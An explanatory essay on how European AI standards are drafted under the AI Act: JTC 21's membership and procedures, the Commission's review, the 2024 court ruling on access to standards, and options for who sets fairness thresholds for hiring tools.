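JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has more than 1,000 experts, the most of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee, according to *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026). In November 2025 it had published or was working on 40 standards, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards.

Experts usually join through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, and often pay a membership fee. They draft the text in five working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers rather than their countries. They work by consensus, so they look for wording that nobody keeps opposing.

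The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without belonging to it, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. After the working group deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote. Since a 2022 change in EU law, only their representatives may decide on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing everyone else, particularly at ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications.

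Before citing a standard, the European Commission reviews it against a checklist, which requires, for example, reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, a trial review of all the drafts found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It could reject a fairness clause for being vague or for falling short of the Act, but not only because it preferred a different kind of fairness.

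In practice its officials may have more influence than that. Seven of them observe JTC 21 without votes, and two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts didn't fit the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge couldn't verify this account, so they treat it with caution.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. CEN and CENELEC also review each of their standards at least every five years.

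### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) therefore searched LinkedIn and similar sources and found 143 people who said they were involved:

| Represents | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
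| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its sample is a small part of the committee. People who advertise their committee work online may also be more likely to come from business.

The Commission, however, told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, whose results are on a platform closed to the public. The two counts are hard to reconcile. Even if all 29 "others" in the first count were officials or independents, its non-business share would be only 45%. Some "independents" may be listed as consultants in the first count. A few months before the questionnaire, the Commission itself had acknowledged to Corporate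 Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

Headcounts also understate industry's influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert described people from seven countries making much the same point, who all turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to say who is paying them. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and other participants then have to argue for changes.

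Groups outside big business have some influence too. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. But it is still an industry group, and its members have reason to want rules that are cheap to follow. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, but its EU grant for standards work averages €366,000 a year. At €100,000 per person per year, that would pay for fewer than four people to cover every subject, including AI.

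Access is worse at the international level. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused to let ETUC, Small Business Standards and the environmental coalition ECOS take part. About 20 of the AI standards from the joint ISO/IEC committee also feed into the European programme, so that committee may make some choices before these groups have a say.

### For and against leaving it to experts

Few legislators could write a reproducible test for a hiring tool. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and the experts credited the international standards bodies with robust procedures, broad membership and a record of standards that made a difference. A vendor that can use one test in thirty countries also saves money, and regulators in those countries can compare the results. Companies have to take part because they know how the systems work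 and will have to apply the standard.

The claim that experts are faster is weaker. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act took 41 months from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal, while the Act itself took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication. Standards may still be easier to revise than laws.

Critics accept much of the case for expertise but deny that it extends to rights. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Engineers can determine the temperature at which a toy catches fire, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many suitable applicants a tool may reject. Roberts and Ziosi themselves conclude that no universal formula for fairness exists, and their interviewees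 saw value-laden issues as one of the standards bodies' main difficulties.

Critics object that private experts make a political choice when a committee sets a number, but somebody has to make that choice. If the committee leaves the number out, each company chooses for itself, which is usually worse for outsiders. One CEN-CENELEC project on trustworthiness planned to give only "example metrics". Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the Act nor the standards would resolve the hard questions.

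Legislators may not mind this. Hennessy and Mügge note that policymakers sometimes like to have sensitive issues resolved out of public view. That may explain why a law that took years of negotiation requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without specifying how much risk that is.

### The 2024 ruling on access

Critics also object that people have to pay to read many of these standards. A standard can cost hundreds of pounds and refer to others that are also for sale. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

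On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned that decision. It had held in 2016, in the *James Elliott* case, that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and so found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

The ruling covers finished standards. As the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out, the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard, and that releasing the working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. On this view, the public gained a right to read EN 18286 only in October 2026, after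 the committee had made all its choices. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, but commenters see only the proposed text, not who wanted it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which must disclose their members and avoid conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every AI company. That is a good argument against the ban, but not against telling the public who employs the experts. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration and described the Commission's review of standards as meaningful. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

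### Disclosing the choice

In a 2024 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave ethical choices to people with the legitimacy to decide for a particular place and use. Standards committees lack the democratic legitimacy to answer ethical questions themselves, but if they only write down whatever consensus they can find, they leave the hardest questions to developers.

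The hiring tool's vendor would have to publish selection rates and error rates for each group, and explain how it decided who was suitable. An employer and its works council could then see that the tool recommends 45% of one group and 31% of the other, and decide whether to accept that difference. Both rates come from the same records, so reporting error rates alongside selection rates takes little extra work.

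This would be a clear improvement on letting each vendor pick the measure that makes its product look best, but the applicant still has no say. If the employer alone makes the local decision, the choice has only moved from the seller to the buyer. Disclosure also needs enforcement, since most employers published nothing under New York's hiring law. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) suggests a central public platform where companies would post their own fairness results and receive a badge for taking part, but it says this would be hard to enforce. A platform would make the results easier to find, but someone would still have to check them.

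### Legislatures and affected people

Others want elected bodies to make the choice. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) argue in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that policymaking has to stay public even when technology carries it out, and that regulators in each field need their own technical staff. A parliament could write the political part of a test in one paragraph, for example by requiring hiring tools to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and leave the sample sizes and the treatment of missing data to a committee.

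When a legislature chooses the values, voters can punish it for its choice. But a majority may care little about a minority's access to jobs, and a number in a statute is hard to correct. As an intermediate option, the EU lets the Commission, which is public but unelected, issue its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026, the Commission wasn't planning to do so.

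A third group wants the people affected to help choose what gets measured. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method prepared for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A project team identifies the people its system may affect and decides how to involve them. Together they look for harms, judge how serious each is, plan responses, and revisit the assessment as circumstances change.

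Rejected applicants could tell a vendor things that no committee would think of, such as that a rejection sent at two in the morning convinces people nobody read their application. The vendor could then measure how often a person reviews a rejection. But applicants disagree with one another, since suitable people in the example's first group may lose interviews if the tool recommends more people from the second. Job seekers also rarely have an organisation to represent them, and the method takes more than 300 pages to describe, which is a lot for a small vendor. Participation is therefore better for finding harms and indicators than for setting thresholds, because any threshold leaves some people worse off.

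### Values that differ or change

Discrimination law varies widely between countries. France, for example, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so a clause that compares ethnic groups would be hard to apply there. Values also change while a system is in use. The EU published the AI Act in 2024 and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images two years later. In the United States, a 2025 executive order moved policy the other way by telling federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. A standard can deal with this in at least three ways:

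| | Fixed clause | Scheduled review | Local profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For the hiring tool** | Every tool needs a ratio of 0.8 | The committee reconsiders the 0.8 at set dates | Each country sets its own measure and limit |
| **Main advantage** | Companies and applicants know what to expect | The rule can follow new evidence and opinion | The rule can fit local law |
| **Main weakness** | One country's or decade's values bind everyone | The same members may make the same choice | Vendors may need several versions |

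Fixed clauses suit harms that cross borders. If one country allowed data centres to emit more, everybody would share the damage, and companies would have a reason to move there. A lenient hiring rule mostly hurts applicants in the country that chose it, so a local profile does less damage to other countries. A local profile can still let a government neglect its own minorities, so it should be able to tighten a common minimum but not loosen it.

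Five years between reviews is a long time for a product that changes every few months. A standard could also require a review after a specific event, such as a court ruling, a new law or monitoring results that show an unexpected harm. A stronger rule would end the presumption of conformity on a set date unless the Commission renewed it. Companies would have a reason to help finish the review on time, but they would face uncertainty if it ran late.

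Even a prompt review doesn't change the tools already in use. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend designs that keep values adjustable where possible instead of fixing them in the technology. A vendor could make the fairness measure a setting, so that an employer could switch from equal error rates to equal selection rates when the law changed. But an employer could also switch to whichever measure suited it, so the tool should record who changed the setting, when and why, and a public authority should decide which settings are allowed.
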